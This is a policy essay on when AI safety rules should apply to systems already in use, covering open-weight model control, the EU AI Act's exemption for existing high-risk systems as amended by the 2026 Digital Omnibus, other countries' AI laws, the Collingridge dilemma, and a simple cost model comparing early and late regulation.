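The developer of an open-weight model may have trained it to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can remove that training from their own copies or run the model without any filter. The developer can stop offering the model but cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded.

Some control over open-weight models remains. Running a large model takes expensive hardware, so many people use these models through hosting companies, which can filter requests or remove a model just as OpenAI can. However, a customer whose host becomes too strict can look for another. Websites that distribute models can also take down the most dangerous versions, which makes them harder for new users to find, though existing copies keep working.

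Developers have more control over the next release than over a model already in use. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from models' training data, so that the models had less dangerous knowledge to recover. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far more than models given safeguards after training. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

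Most people will switch to a newer model anyway if it is cheaper or better, as most Californian truckers bought newer trucks. But someone who keeps an old model because it will help with an attack has no reason to switch. Fast replacement therefore reduces the number of unsafe copies much more than it reduces the danger from deliberate misuse.

### Trucks that come back and cars sold for cash

A car sold for cash to a stranger is hard to recall, because the seller may not know who has it or where it is. AI systems range from ones that are easier to reach than a registered truck to ones that are harder to find than that car:

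| System | Who can change it | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on the provider's website | Provider | Every request |
| Snapshot that a business rents | Provider can filter or retire it | Every request, but the customer needs time to retest |
| Driver assistance in a connected car | Carmaker | The next software update |
| Model on a customer's closed network | Customer, with files from the supplier | Contract renewal, if the contract covers updates |
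| Open-weight model at a hosting company | Hosting company | Every request, until the customer changes hosts |
| Open-weight copy on a private computer | Whoever has the copy | None |

The provider of a chatbot, or of fixed model versions that customers rent, knows who its customers are and can set a date after which the old version stops working. The owner of a model on a closed network is also known, but does not have to submit it for inspection. There is no record of who holds private copies of open-weight models.

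California operated its own checkpoint, but the provider controls the checkpoint for a hosted model. A provider that fears losing customers may decide not to use it. OpenAI, for example, brought GPT-4o back within days when paying customers complained. A regulator who wants a hosted model changed therefore has to make the provider act. This is still much easier than finding every copy of a model, because a handful of companies run the most widely used ones.

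## What do AI laws require of systems already in use?

A provider can often change a hosted model within days, but the law may not require it to. The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and its bans apply to systems of any age. Providers of older general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have until 2027 to comply. But a company that already sells software for screening job applicants may never have to meet the act's rules for such software.

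Article 111 of the act covers systems that are already on the market. Legislators amended it in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. These are the current dates, from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026):

| Type of system | Counts as existing if on the market before | Must comply by |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2027 |
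| Generator of synthetic content (duty to mark its output) | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk system for private customers | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the type | No date, unless its design changes significantly |
| High-risk system for public authorities | The same dates | August 2, 2030 |
| AI component of certain large EU databases | August 2, 2027 | December 31, 2030 |

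The databases in the last row include those that EU countries use for visas and border control. The amended law sets a deadline of August 2, 2030 for public authorities, but some guides give the wrong date. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, for example, gives December 31, 2030.

Providers of general-purpose models already in use must comply, but they get more time. GPT-4o, for example, came out in 2024, so OpenAI has until August 2027 to comply if it still offers the model in Europe. Most of the requirements concern documentation, such as a public summary of the training data, so a provider can meet them without changing the model. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

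### An exemption with no end date

The act classifies a system as "high-risk" if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring, grading students and policing. The category also includes AI safety components in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

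None of this applies to an existing high-risk system for private customers until its design changes significantly. The European Commission's *Recital 177*, part of the act's explanatory preamble, justifies the exemption as a way to give companies legal certainty and time to adapt, and to let people keep using systems they depend on. The need for time to adapt would justify a delay, but this exemption has no end date. Legislators set an end date only for public authorities, citing public accountability.

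The act exempts old systems from both training-data standards and requirements for human oversight and monitoring. Shavell's model supports only the first exemption. A company that has already trained its AI model might have to rebuild it to meet new data standards, and that could cost more than it is worth. But human oversight and monitoring are daily work, like Shavell's tank inspections, so his model doesn't justify exempting old systems from them.

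### What ends the exemption?

A "significant change" means essentially the same as a "substantial modification," a term the act uses elsewhere. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, this includes any change that may affect whether the system complies, such as a new operating system or software architecture, and any change to the system's intended purpose. Changes a system makes to itself as it learns do not count if the provider planned them and had them assessed before the system went on sale.

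That last rule is hard to apply to old systems. An exempt system may never have gone through the assessment, so it is unclear how its provider could show that anyone had assessed the planned changes. Guidelines might settle this, but the EU's AI Office was still preparing them in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

If a hiring tool runs on a snapshot of a general-purpose model and the provider retires that snapshot, the tool's maker has to switch to a newer model, which may rank applicants differently. A regulator could reasonably call that a significant change, and the tool would lose its exemption because of another company's decision. Many AI products may come under the act this way within a few years.

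The trigger could also discourage improvements, as a similar trigger did at old power plants. If the maker finds a fairer way to rank applicants but has to redesign the tool to use it, the redesign may subject the tool to all the act's high-risk duties, which the maker can avoid by leaving the tool as it is.

### A hiring tool first sold in November 2027

The 2026 amendment also settled what "already on the market" means for a product sold in many units. Recital 39 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies the exemption to a "type and model," so a company that lawfully put one unit on the market before the cut-off can keep selling others as long as the design stays the same.

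Take a company that sells its hiring tool to one private employer in November 2027, a few weeks before the cut-off of December 2. In 2029 it sells the same tool, unchanged, to 1,000 more. Neither the company nor any of those employers has to meet the high-risk rules. Small differences in the story change the result:

| What happens | Do the high-risk rules apply? |
|---|---|
| The company sells the unchanged tool to private employers in 2029 | No |
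| It offers a version of the tool for public authorities, also on the market before the cut-off | Yes, by August 2, 2030 |
| It significantly redesigns the tool in 2029 | Yes, for the redesigned tool |
| A competitor first sells a nearly identical tool in January 2028 | Yes, from the start |

This exemption is more generous than the one for American power plants. A utility could keep an old boiler, but a new boiler built to the same plans was not exempt. Under the AI Act, the number of exempt systems in use can keep growing after the rules take effect.

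The exempt hiring tool still has to comply with European data protection and discrimination law. The "type and model" reading appears in a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but is not itself binding, so a court could read Article 111 more narrowly. To check the company's claim, a regulator would need records showing when it made the first sale and whether the design has changed since, and most of those records would be the company's own.

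### What the 2026 amendment changed

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The omnibus postponed both dates. It also moved the cut-off for the exemption, which had been August 2, 2026, for every high-risk system:

| | Rules start: original date | Rules start: new date | Exempt if sold before: original date | Exempt if sold before: new date |
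|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2028 |

The rules for regulated products now start one year later, but the cut-off for exempting products already on sale is two years later. Under the original text, a medical device that went on sale in early 2027 would have had to comply that August, but now it may never have to. Legislators did not change the 2030 deadline for public authorities.

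The omnibus gave providers of existing text, image, audio and video generators four extra months, until December 2, 2026, to mark their output as artificial. Van Eecke and Eastwood (2025), in *European Union's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes for Companies*, describe this as time to "retrofit" the systems with watermarks, metadata or other digital tags. The extension did not cover the act's other transparency duties, such as those for systems that interact directly with people, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Companies do not have to label content they published before the rules applied, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

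Also on December 2, the EU banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applies to existing systems as well as new ones. It covers systems made for this purpose and others that foreseeably produce such images because they lack reasonable safeguards. If users get around the safeguards, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures, but what counts as reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system. The European Parliament and Council give the example of open-source releases, where a developer cannot reach every copy.

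### Who wanted more time?

In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, publicly asked the Commission to pause parts of the act for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were making Europe less competitive. The Commission proposed the omnibus that November.

The official reason for the delay was that preparations were late. The European technical standards that companies can follow to show they comply with the act were not ready, and many countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The European Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the original date could significantly raise the cost of complying. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original act and is not an obvious ally of the companies, writes in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (2026) that the old date was widely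 considered unworkable for industry.

Governments explained their positions in written comments in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). Estonia supported a delay because companies and public bodies needed time to adjust once the standards existed. Germany wanted a fixed 12-month extension for both groups of high-risk systems. Sweden strongly supported the dates that became law.

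The Commission first proposed that the rules apply 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. Parliament and the governments rejected this in favor of fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but legislators will face the same pressure if the standards are late again. On September 1, 2026, Verfassungsblog (2026) reported that the European standards bodies were still working on the standards.

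Some companies wanted to be removed entirely from the act's high-risk rules, arguing that makers of machinery, toys and medical devices already had to follow safety laws specific to those products. Parliament sided with them, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, personally lobbied other governments and the Commission. According to Caroli, machinery was the only one of twelve product sectors to be removed. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

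Parliament approved the omnibus in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It took effect on July 27, six days before the high-risk rules would have started.

### Lagodinsky's loophole

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called the treatment of existing systems "a loophole" and "a weak spot." He was concerned that companies would hurry to sell systems before the deadline, especially the riskiest ones, because those carry the most obligations (Soares, 2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). Caroli told Soares that a hiring system sold before December 2027 might stay outside the act "indefinitely." Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, predicted that a large share of the high-risk systems released by then would never have to comply.

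Companies do have an incentive to release products before the cut-off, but its strength depends on how long they can sell a product without changing it. A chatbot maker that froze its design in 2027 would soon lose customers to better products. A medical device or an employer's screening software might sell unchanged for years, because buyers who have tested it prefer it to stay the same. The first cut-off is still a year away, so nobody can yet tell how many companies will rush to beat it.

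Spain told the other governments that the exemption left old high-risk systems "devoid of effective regulatory oversight" and proposed that all such systems comply by August 2, 2030, the deadline for public authorities. That would have turned a permanent exemption into prospective grandfathering, with more than four years' notice. But Spain called the change "highly desirable" and not a red line, and the final law does not include it.

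In 2021, before the act passed, two data protection authorities, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, opposed exempting systems already on the market. They repeated the objection when the Commission proposed the delay, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, urged Parliament to reject the omnibus in its statement *AI Omnibus deal* (2026), warning that companies could now treat the period before a law applies as "a second chance to weaken rules they dislike."

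The shorter delay for marking synthetic content met more resistance from governments. Poland called it a red line, because fact-checkers and online platforms need the marks to detect manipulated content, including around elections. Belgium, Greece, Spain and Austria also opposed it. The Commission had proposed six months and Parliament three, and they agreed on four. The opponents may have had more success here because deepfakes were a visible problem affecting voters and politicians, whereas a rejected job applicant may not know that software was involved.

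Austria also suggested applying the high-risk rules on time but postponing the penalties. Regulators could have given guidance or asked for corrections in the meantime. The proposal would have kept the original cut-off, so systems first sold in 2027 would not have become exempt.

### Do other AI laws reach older models?

South Korea did something similar to what Austria proposed. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, but the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. None of the other major AI laws has an exemption as broad as the EU's:

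| Law | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach models released earlier? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Partly |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Partly |
| Colorado's AI law | Replacement takes effect January 1, 2027 | Yes, if a company still uses them for covered decisions |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since January 22, 2026, with fines suspended at first | Yes, with no general exemption |
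| China's labelling rules | In force since September 1, 2025 | Yes, for what they generate from that date |

California's law covers developers of the largest models. The biggest of these companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from their older models. Developers must also report serious safety incidents, whatever the model's age, but they have to publish a safety report only when they release a new model or substantially modify an old one. New York amended its law to follow California's closely.

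Colorado's legislature passed an AI law in 2024, postponed its start from February to June 2026, and replaced it before it took effect with a narrower law. The new law regulates the use of software in important decisions about people, such as hiring, so a Colorado employer has the same duties whether it bought its hiring tool in 2020 or 2029.

China also requires online services to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata, and a service that opened in 2023 had to start labelling on the same day as a new one. The government published the rules less than six months before they took effect. A labelling duty is easier to apply to old systems than most of the EU's high-risk rules, because a provider can add the label after the model produces the content.

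## Should AI safety requirements come early or late?

A safety rule that takes effect before a technology spreads makes retrofits unnecessary, but regulators have to guess what will go wrong. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote. By the time the need is obvious, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming." Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues quote this passage in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) to defend the EU's AI Act.

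Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 engineers could still have changed its design easily, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution it would cause. By the time people understood the harm, other technologies depended on the car, so changing it meant changing them too.

Collingridge thought control was still possible. Because he expected forecasts to fail, he recommended choices that are easy to correct, meaning that people can find a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. He admitted that this flexibility is usually expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that nobody can decide how much flexibility is worth paying for without the forecasts that Collingridge ruled out. In 1908, for instance, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. Croy more modestly advises developing several versions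 of a new technology and making sure that some of them are easy to correct.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010) point out in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* that Collingridge was also vague about what counts as "early." In late 2026, AI is at both an early and a late stage, because many businesses already depend on current models but nobody yet depends on the models that companies will release next year.

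Governments have often done better than the dilemma suggests. Edward Parson, the historian of the ozone negotiations, reviewed their record in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016) and found that regulators usually caught up when a new technology did harm in a familiar way. A new engine, for example, still emits known gases, so they knew what to measure. They also managed nuclear power fairly well without fully understanding the worst accidents, because a few competent organizations ran the plants and could build in several layers of protection. The hardest cases, in which Parson included AI, were technologies with many possible uses, whose harms depend on what people do with them.

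Hosted models share one advantage of nuclear plants, since a handful of companies run the most popular ones. Open-weight models are more like another of Parson's examples, the $200 gene-editing kit that hobbyists can use at home. For the kits, he saw only two broad options: restrict the technology earlier, during research and development, or accept the risk.

### The case for early rules

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that the case for a rule can get weaker even as evidence accumulates. Closing a border may keep out a new disease in the first weeks, when little is known about it. Months later more is known, but the disease is already in the country, so closing the border achieves much less. Similarly, proof that an open-weight model is dangerous is less useful after thousands of people have downloaded it.

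Growing dependence on AI models is another reason to set safety requirements early. Many companies build their products on the same few models, so one flaw can appear in all those products at once. A rule that applies before a model's release addresses the flaw in one place, while a later rule may require each company to change and retest its own product.

The speed of AI progress also makes waiting risky. The computing power used to train models grew four- to fivefold a year on average between 2010 and 2024, according to Kolt and colleagues. Researchers can predict fairly well how more computing power will improve a model's average performance in training, but not which new abilities it will gain. For example, OpenAI's o3 solved more than 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test on which earlier models had scored 2 percent. The mathematician Terence Tao had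 expected the problems to "resist AIs for several years at least."

AI models have continued to improve quickly through 2026. A regulator who spends two years showing that a model is dangerous may finish after most people have switched to a more capable one. But fast progress also makes early rules harder to write, because a safeguard designed for this year's models may not work on next year's.

Eguiluz and colleagues, two of whom work for the online classifieds group Adevinta, argue that strict rules can help an industry succeed. One of their examples is aviation. In 1959, a passenger in the United States or Canada had a 1-in-25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure, compared with about 1 in 29 million in the United States or the EU in recent years. Better aircraft explain some of this improvement, and regulators wrote many aviation rules after crashes. Another example, the American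 drug-testing law of 1962, came after thalidomide had caused severe abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies. These cases show that an industry can thrive under strict rules, but most of the rules came late.

### Would early rules lose the race?

Opponents of early rules often warn that a country that regulates AI will fall behind its rivals. Vice President J.D. Vance told a 2025 summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off."

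Abiri (2025) replies in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that a lead in AI does not last long enough to justify giving up safety rules. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. Abiri also denies that regulation slows innovation much and cites a review of environmental rules that found generally small effects on competitiveness.

Neither reply is conclusive, because a lead of a few months could be valuable if models improve a lot in that time, and environmental rules are an imperfect guide to AI. Short leads also weaken the case for regulation, since a country that restrains its own companies may soon face the same dangerous abilities in models from elsewhere. Early rules work better against a risk that comes mainly from a country's own companies, or when other countries adopt similar rules.

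### The case for waiting

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that new technologies rarely need new laws. He sees people marvel at inventions, then fear them, then regulate them, from the printing press to comic books and video games. He thinks legislators should instead rely on general law, such as the rules on fraud and negligence, and let courts apply it to new cases.

His first reason is that legislators cannot know enough about a fast-changing technology to write good rules for it. Older cases support him, since California's first exhaust standards increased emissions of one pollutant and users could evade the police access built into the Clipper chip. This objection is strongest against rules that prescribe a design, and weaker against a duty to report serious accidents, which requires much less foresight.

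Dickinson also expects large technology companies to shape the rules to suit themselves. Small competitors may then struggle to afford compliance. A legislature can limit this problem by regulating only the largest developers, as California did. Large companies can also influence a rule that comes late. By then, more customers depend on them, and they may win an exemption for existing products that their new competitors don't get.

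Early rules can also become outdated, and amending them can be slow and legally risky for agencies. An agency that is too slow to fix an early rule may also be too slow to write a late one, but a bad rule does damage while it stays in force. Some AI laws are easier to adjust than others. For example, the European Commission can change certain parts of the AI Act without new legislation. But rules that are easy to change can also be easy to remove. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025.

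The claim that existing law is adequate is the most doubtful part of the argument. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* (2023) describes large gaps in software liability. Users often accept license terms that assign the risk to them, and many disputes end in private settlements that set no precedent. The article quotes two legal scholars who found that no court had ever treated a failure to write reasonably secure software as professional negligence. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, prosecutors charged the person behind the wheel, not the company, although the software had failed to recognize the victim as a pedestrian.

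Courts could fill these gaps case by case, as Dickinson hopes. But they act after somebody has suffered harm, and a lawsuit is little use if nobody can trace the harm to a model or if the company responsible cannot pay.

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) note in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that supporters of light AI regulation point to the 1990s, when American policy shielded internet companies and a huge industry grew. Those who favor precaution blame the same kind of protection for social media's effects on mental health and democracy. Both could be right, because a policy that helped young companies may have done more harm after they became powerful.

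### A simple timing model

The choice depends on several quantities, and a short calculation shows how they interact. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose that it costs c to build a safeguard into each unit of a technology now. The safeguard will prove necessary with probability p, and a rule written now will work with probability e. If the government waits and the safeguard does prove necessary, the loss per unit is

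L = h + s·k·c + (1 − s)·H

where h is the harm during the delay and s is the chance that a retrofit then happens. The retrofit costs k times as much as building the safeguard in from the start. If the retrofit never happens, the lasting harm is H.

The expected cost of waiting is therefore p·L. Acting early costs c whatever happens, plus p·(1 − e)·L for the chance that the safeguard was necessary but the early rule didn't work. Acting early is cheaper when

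c < p·e·L

Let c = 1, so that every figure is a multiple of the safeguard's price. Let p = 0.3 and h = 0. The table compares a hosted model that is as cheap to change later as now, a system that costs four times as much to change later, and an open-weight model that nobody can change after release:

| System | L | Cost of waiting | Cost of acting early if e = 0.5 | Cost of acting early if e = 1 |
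|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model (s = 1, k = 1) | 1 | 0.30 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| Costly retrofit (s = 1, k = 4) | 4 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Open-weight model (s = 0, H = 10) | 10 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 1.00 |

If an early rule has only an even chance of working, acting early is cheaper only for the open-weight model. Even a fourfold increase in cost from waiting does not justify paying now for a safeguard that will probably turn out to be unnecessary or badly designed. Acting early also becomes cheaper for the costly retrofit once e, the chance that the early rule works, passes about 0.83.

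These results assume that the government will always carry out a retrofit if it is possible, but Honolulu and the banks' supervisors did not. Suppose a missed retrofit would do lasting harm of 10 in every case, and e is again 0.5. Acting early is then better for the costly retrofit if the chance of a later retrofit is below about 56 percent, and for the hosted model if it is below about 37 percent. A technology that engineers can easily change may therefore still need an early rule if its owners are likely to block a later one.

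Harm during the delay can also make acting early the better choice. If a hosted model could do harm worth six times the safeguard's cost before anyone fixed it, L would rise to 7 and acting early would be slightly cheaper.

The calculation leaves out the products that an early rule might discourage and the small companies it might keep out of the market. It also assumes that a later retrofit works perfectly and costs at least as much as an early safeguard, but safeguards can become much cheaper, as Anthropic's filters did in roughly a year. A government may also be willing to pay more than the average loss to avoid a rare catastrophe.

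Croy's objection applies here too, because nobody can measure p or e for most AI risks. The calculation is more useful for finding out what two people disagree about. Both may think a danger is unlikely, for example, while only one doubts that any government would manage a retrofit.

### Four designs between acting and waiting

A legislature has options between passing a complete set of rules now and passing none until later. It can temporarily exempt existing systems, or announce a rule years before it applies. It can also make duties depend on what a model can do, or start by requiring companies to keep their systems easy to trace and change.

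In the older cases, retrofits tended to succeed when officials had a checkpoint, owners could buy a proven device, and those who complied had a stake in the rule. The four designs do differently on these tests:

| Design | Checkpoint | Time to develop a proven safeguard | Stake for those who comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption that expires | Must already exist | Yes, for existing systems | Strong |
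| Prospective grandfathering | Must already exist | Yes | Strong for those who prepare early |
| Capability threshold | Release, if testing is compulsory | Only until a model reaches the threshold | Moderate |
| Traceable and changeable systems | Yes | Not needed at first | Weak |

### Exemptions that expire

American cities have long used temporary exemptions in zoning. A city that bans billboards or adult bookstores from a district may let the existing ones stay for a fixed period, a practice called amortization. In cases collected in *Prospective Grandfathering* (Serkin and Vandenbergh, 2018), the period ranged from 30 days for billboards to eight years for an adult business. Most courts accept amortization if the owner has enough time to recover the investment, although some states forbid it.

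Cities adopted these time limits because the exempt businesses did not close as planners had expected. Zoning kept out new competitors, so the only gas station in an area could do very well. The EU's exemption for existing high-risk AI systems could protect their makers from competition in the same way.

An end date for the exemption would remove this advantage, and competitors that had already complied would have a reason to defend the date, as California's truckers did. The exemption could also be much shorter than a power plant's, because an employer or insurer mainly needs time to test a replacement, which should take months or perhaps a couple of years.

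The exemption still needs a checkpoint when it ends, so it would not work for private copies of an open-weight model.

### Prospective grandfathering

Serkin and Vandenbergh propose setting a rule's deadline before companies have built most of the units it will cover. They developed the idea for natural gas plants, which emit about half as much carbon dioxide as coal plants but would have to close by about 2050 to meet climate goals. They suggest passing a ban now that would take effect around 2050, so that anyone who builds a gas plant in the meantime knows how long it has to earn back its cost.

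They compare this to the way some American cities map future streets. If a city later builds the street, it pays the owner for the land but not for any building added after the map came out.

A distant date also gives owners less reason to fight. At 6 percent interest, a $1 billion loss in 30 years is equivalent to about $170 million today. Serkin and Vandenbergh would reduce opposition further by letting utilities recover the cost of gas plants from their customers sooner. In exchange, the utilities would have a weaker claim to compensation when the ban took effect.

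Discounting would reduce AI companies' losses much less. With two years' notice, a $1 billion loss would still be equivalent to about $890 million today. The short commercial life of AI models helps more. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for little more than a year, so a company with two years' notice could meet many new requirements in its next model instead of changing an old one.

Companies would also gain nothing by rushing products out before the deadline, because old and new systems would have to comply on the same day. The EU's rule for existing general-purpose models comes close to this, but its exemption for existing high-risk systems gives companies a reason to rush.

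The main weakness of setting a date in advance is that a later legislature can change it. Serkin and Vandenbergh accept that there is "nothing binding" about such a rule, and rely on inertia to keep it in place. Congress delayed both the phase-out of incandescent light bulbs and the switch to digital television when industry resisted, though both eventually happened. The EU has already postponed its high-risk AI rules once. Companies that had prepared on time gained nothing by it, and other companies may be slower to prepare for the new date.

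A legislature could make postponement less likely by setting intermediate deadlines, as Congress did for the railways in 2015. An AI company might have to publish its test plan in the first year and show a working safeguard in the second. Regulators would then learn of delays while they could still act on them.

### Duties that start at a capability threshold

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a safety requirement takes effect. For example, a law might require strict filters and security once a model can give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Developers of weaker models would not have to pay for safeguards they don't need. People who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive may still agree on what to do if it does.

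Conditional laws have a long history. In the nineteenth century, Congress let the president impose tariffs on a country if he found that free trade with it had become "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable." A capability threshold works the same way, except that the trigger is a test result instead of a president's finding.

The test for whether a model has passed the threshold is also the weak point of this approach. New abilities can appear suddenly, so a model may pass the threshold before anyone checks. A reasoning model that was below the threshold at release may pass it later, because it can gain abilities by using more computing power to answer a question. Developers also have a reason to avoid finding out whether a model has passed, much as utilities tried to avoid the modifications that would have ended their plants' exemption. The law would need to require tests before release and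 after major changes, preferably by someone other than the developer.

Training compute, the computing power used to train a model, is easier to measure than ability, but thresholds based on it go out of date quickly. If the compute used for the largest models kept growing four- to fivefold a year, a threshold set at the level of today's largest model would, two years later, cover models trained with only a sixteenth to a twenty-fifth of the compute used for the largest model at that time. More efficient training can also produce dangerous abilities below the threshold.

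A missed threshold may be a temporary mistake for a hosted model, since the provider can add filters afterward, but a permanent one for an open-weight model. A law that treated the two alike would be too strict for hosted models or too weak for open-weight ones, so the threshold should probably be lower for releasing a model's parameters than for offering it as a service.

The safeguard also has to exist when a model reaches the threshold. Otherwise the government must either block the release or allow it without the safeguard, and companies will push hard for the second option, as the railways did in 2015. Developers should therefore have to demonstrate a safeguard while their models are still some way below the threshold.

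### Keeping systems traceable and changeable

The last design comes closest to Collingridge's advice. A legislature requires companies to keep their AI systems open to new safeguards, so it doesn't have to guess which ones will be needed. A provider might have to record which businesses use each version of a model and be able to filter or withdraw any version. Contracts could set a date by which customers must be ready to switch to a newer version.

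These duties increase s, the chance in the timing model that a retrofit happens. In the earlier example of a costly retrofit, lasting harm is 10 if the retrofit never happens. If traceability raised s from 50 to 90 percent in that example, L would fall from 7 to 4.6. Since the safeguard has a 30 percent chance of proving necessary, the expected saving is 0.72, so traceability would be worth up to 72 percent of the safeguard's price. The saving does not depend on e, because nobody has to choose the safeguard yet.

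This partly answers Croy. A company still can't know exactly how much flexibility it will need, but much of it costs little to provide for a hosted model, because the provider already controls the computers and knows its customers.

Collingridge also advised finding mistakes early, and voluntary reporting may not be enough to do that. Many businesses joined an American government program for sharing information about cyberattacks, but few had shared anything useful by 2020, according to CSIS. Airlines have done better by giving incident reports to Mitre, a nonprofit research organization that passes on anonymous lessons, so they don't have to hand damaging information directly to regulators or competitors.

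Customers need some flexibility too. Genus and Stirling stress in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge also wanted societies to keep several technical options open and avoid relying on any one technology. A hospital or bank that has tested two models can switch if one proves dangerous, but a customer that can use only one model will have a strong reason to oppose its withdrawal.

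This design provides the checkpoint that many retrofits lacked, but does not ensure that anyone will use it. Bank supervisors, for example, rarely used the penalties they had. Companies that keep good records also gain little from defending the rule against repeal, unless their competitors save a lot of money by ignoring it.

The power to change every copy of a system can also be dangerous, a worry behind the disputes over encryption and the Pentagon's use of Claude. A legislature could require providers to protect this access, record each use, and let customers with sensitive uses test an update before installing it.

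Open-weight models are the hardest case for this design. A developer can record who downloads a model from its own website, but not who copies it afterward, so the last practical checkpoint is the decision to publish the parameters. A developer could first offer the model only as a hosted service, see how people misuse it, and publish it later if the problems are manageable. That would delay researchers and small companies who want to run or modify the model themselves, but give the developer time to correct mistakes while it still controls every copy.
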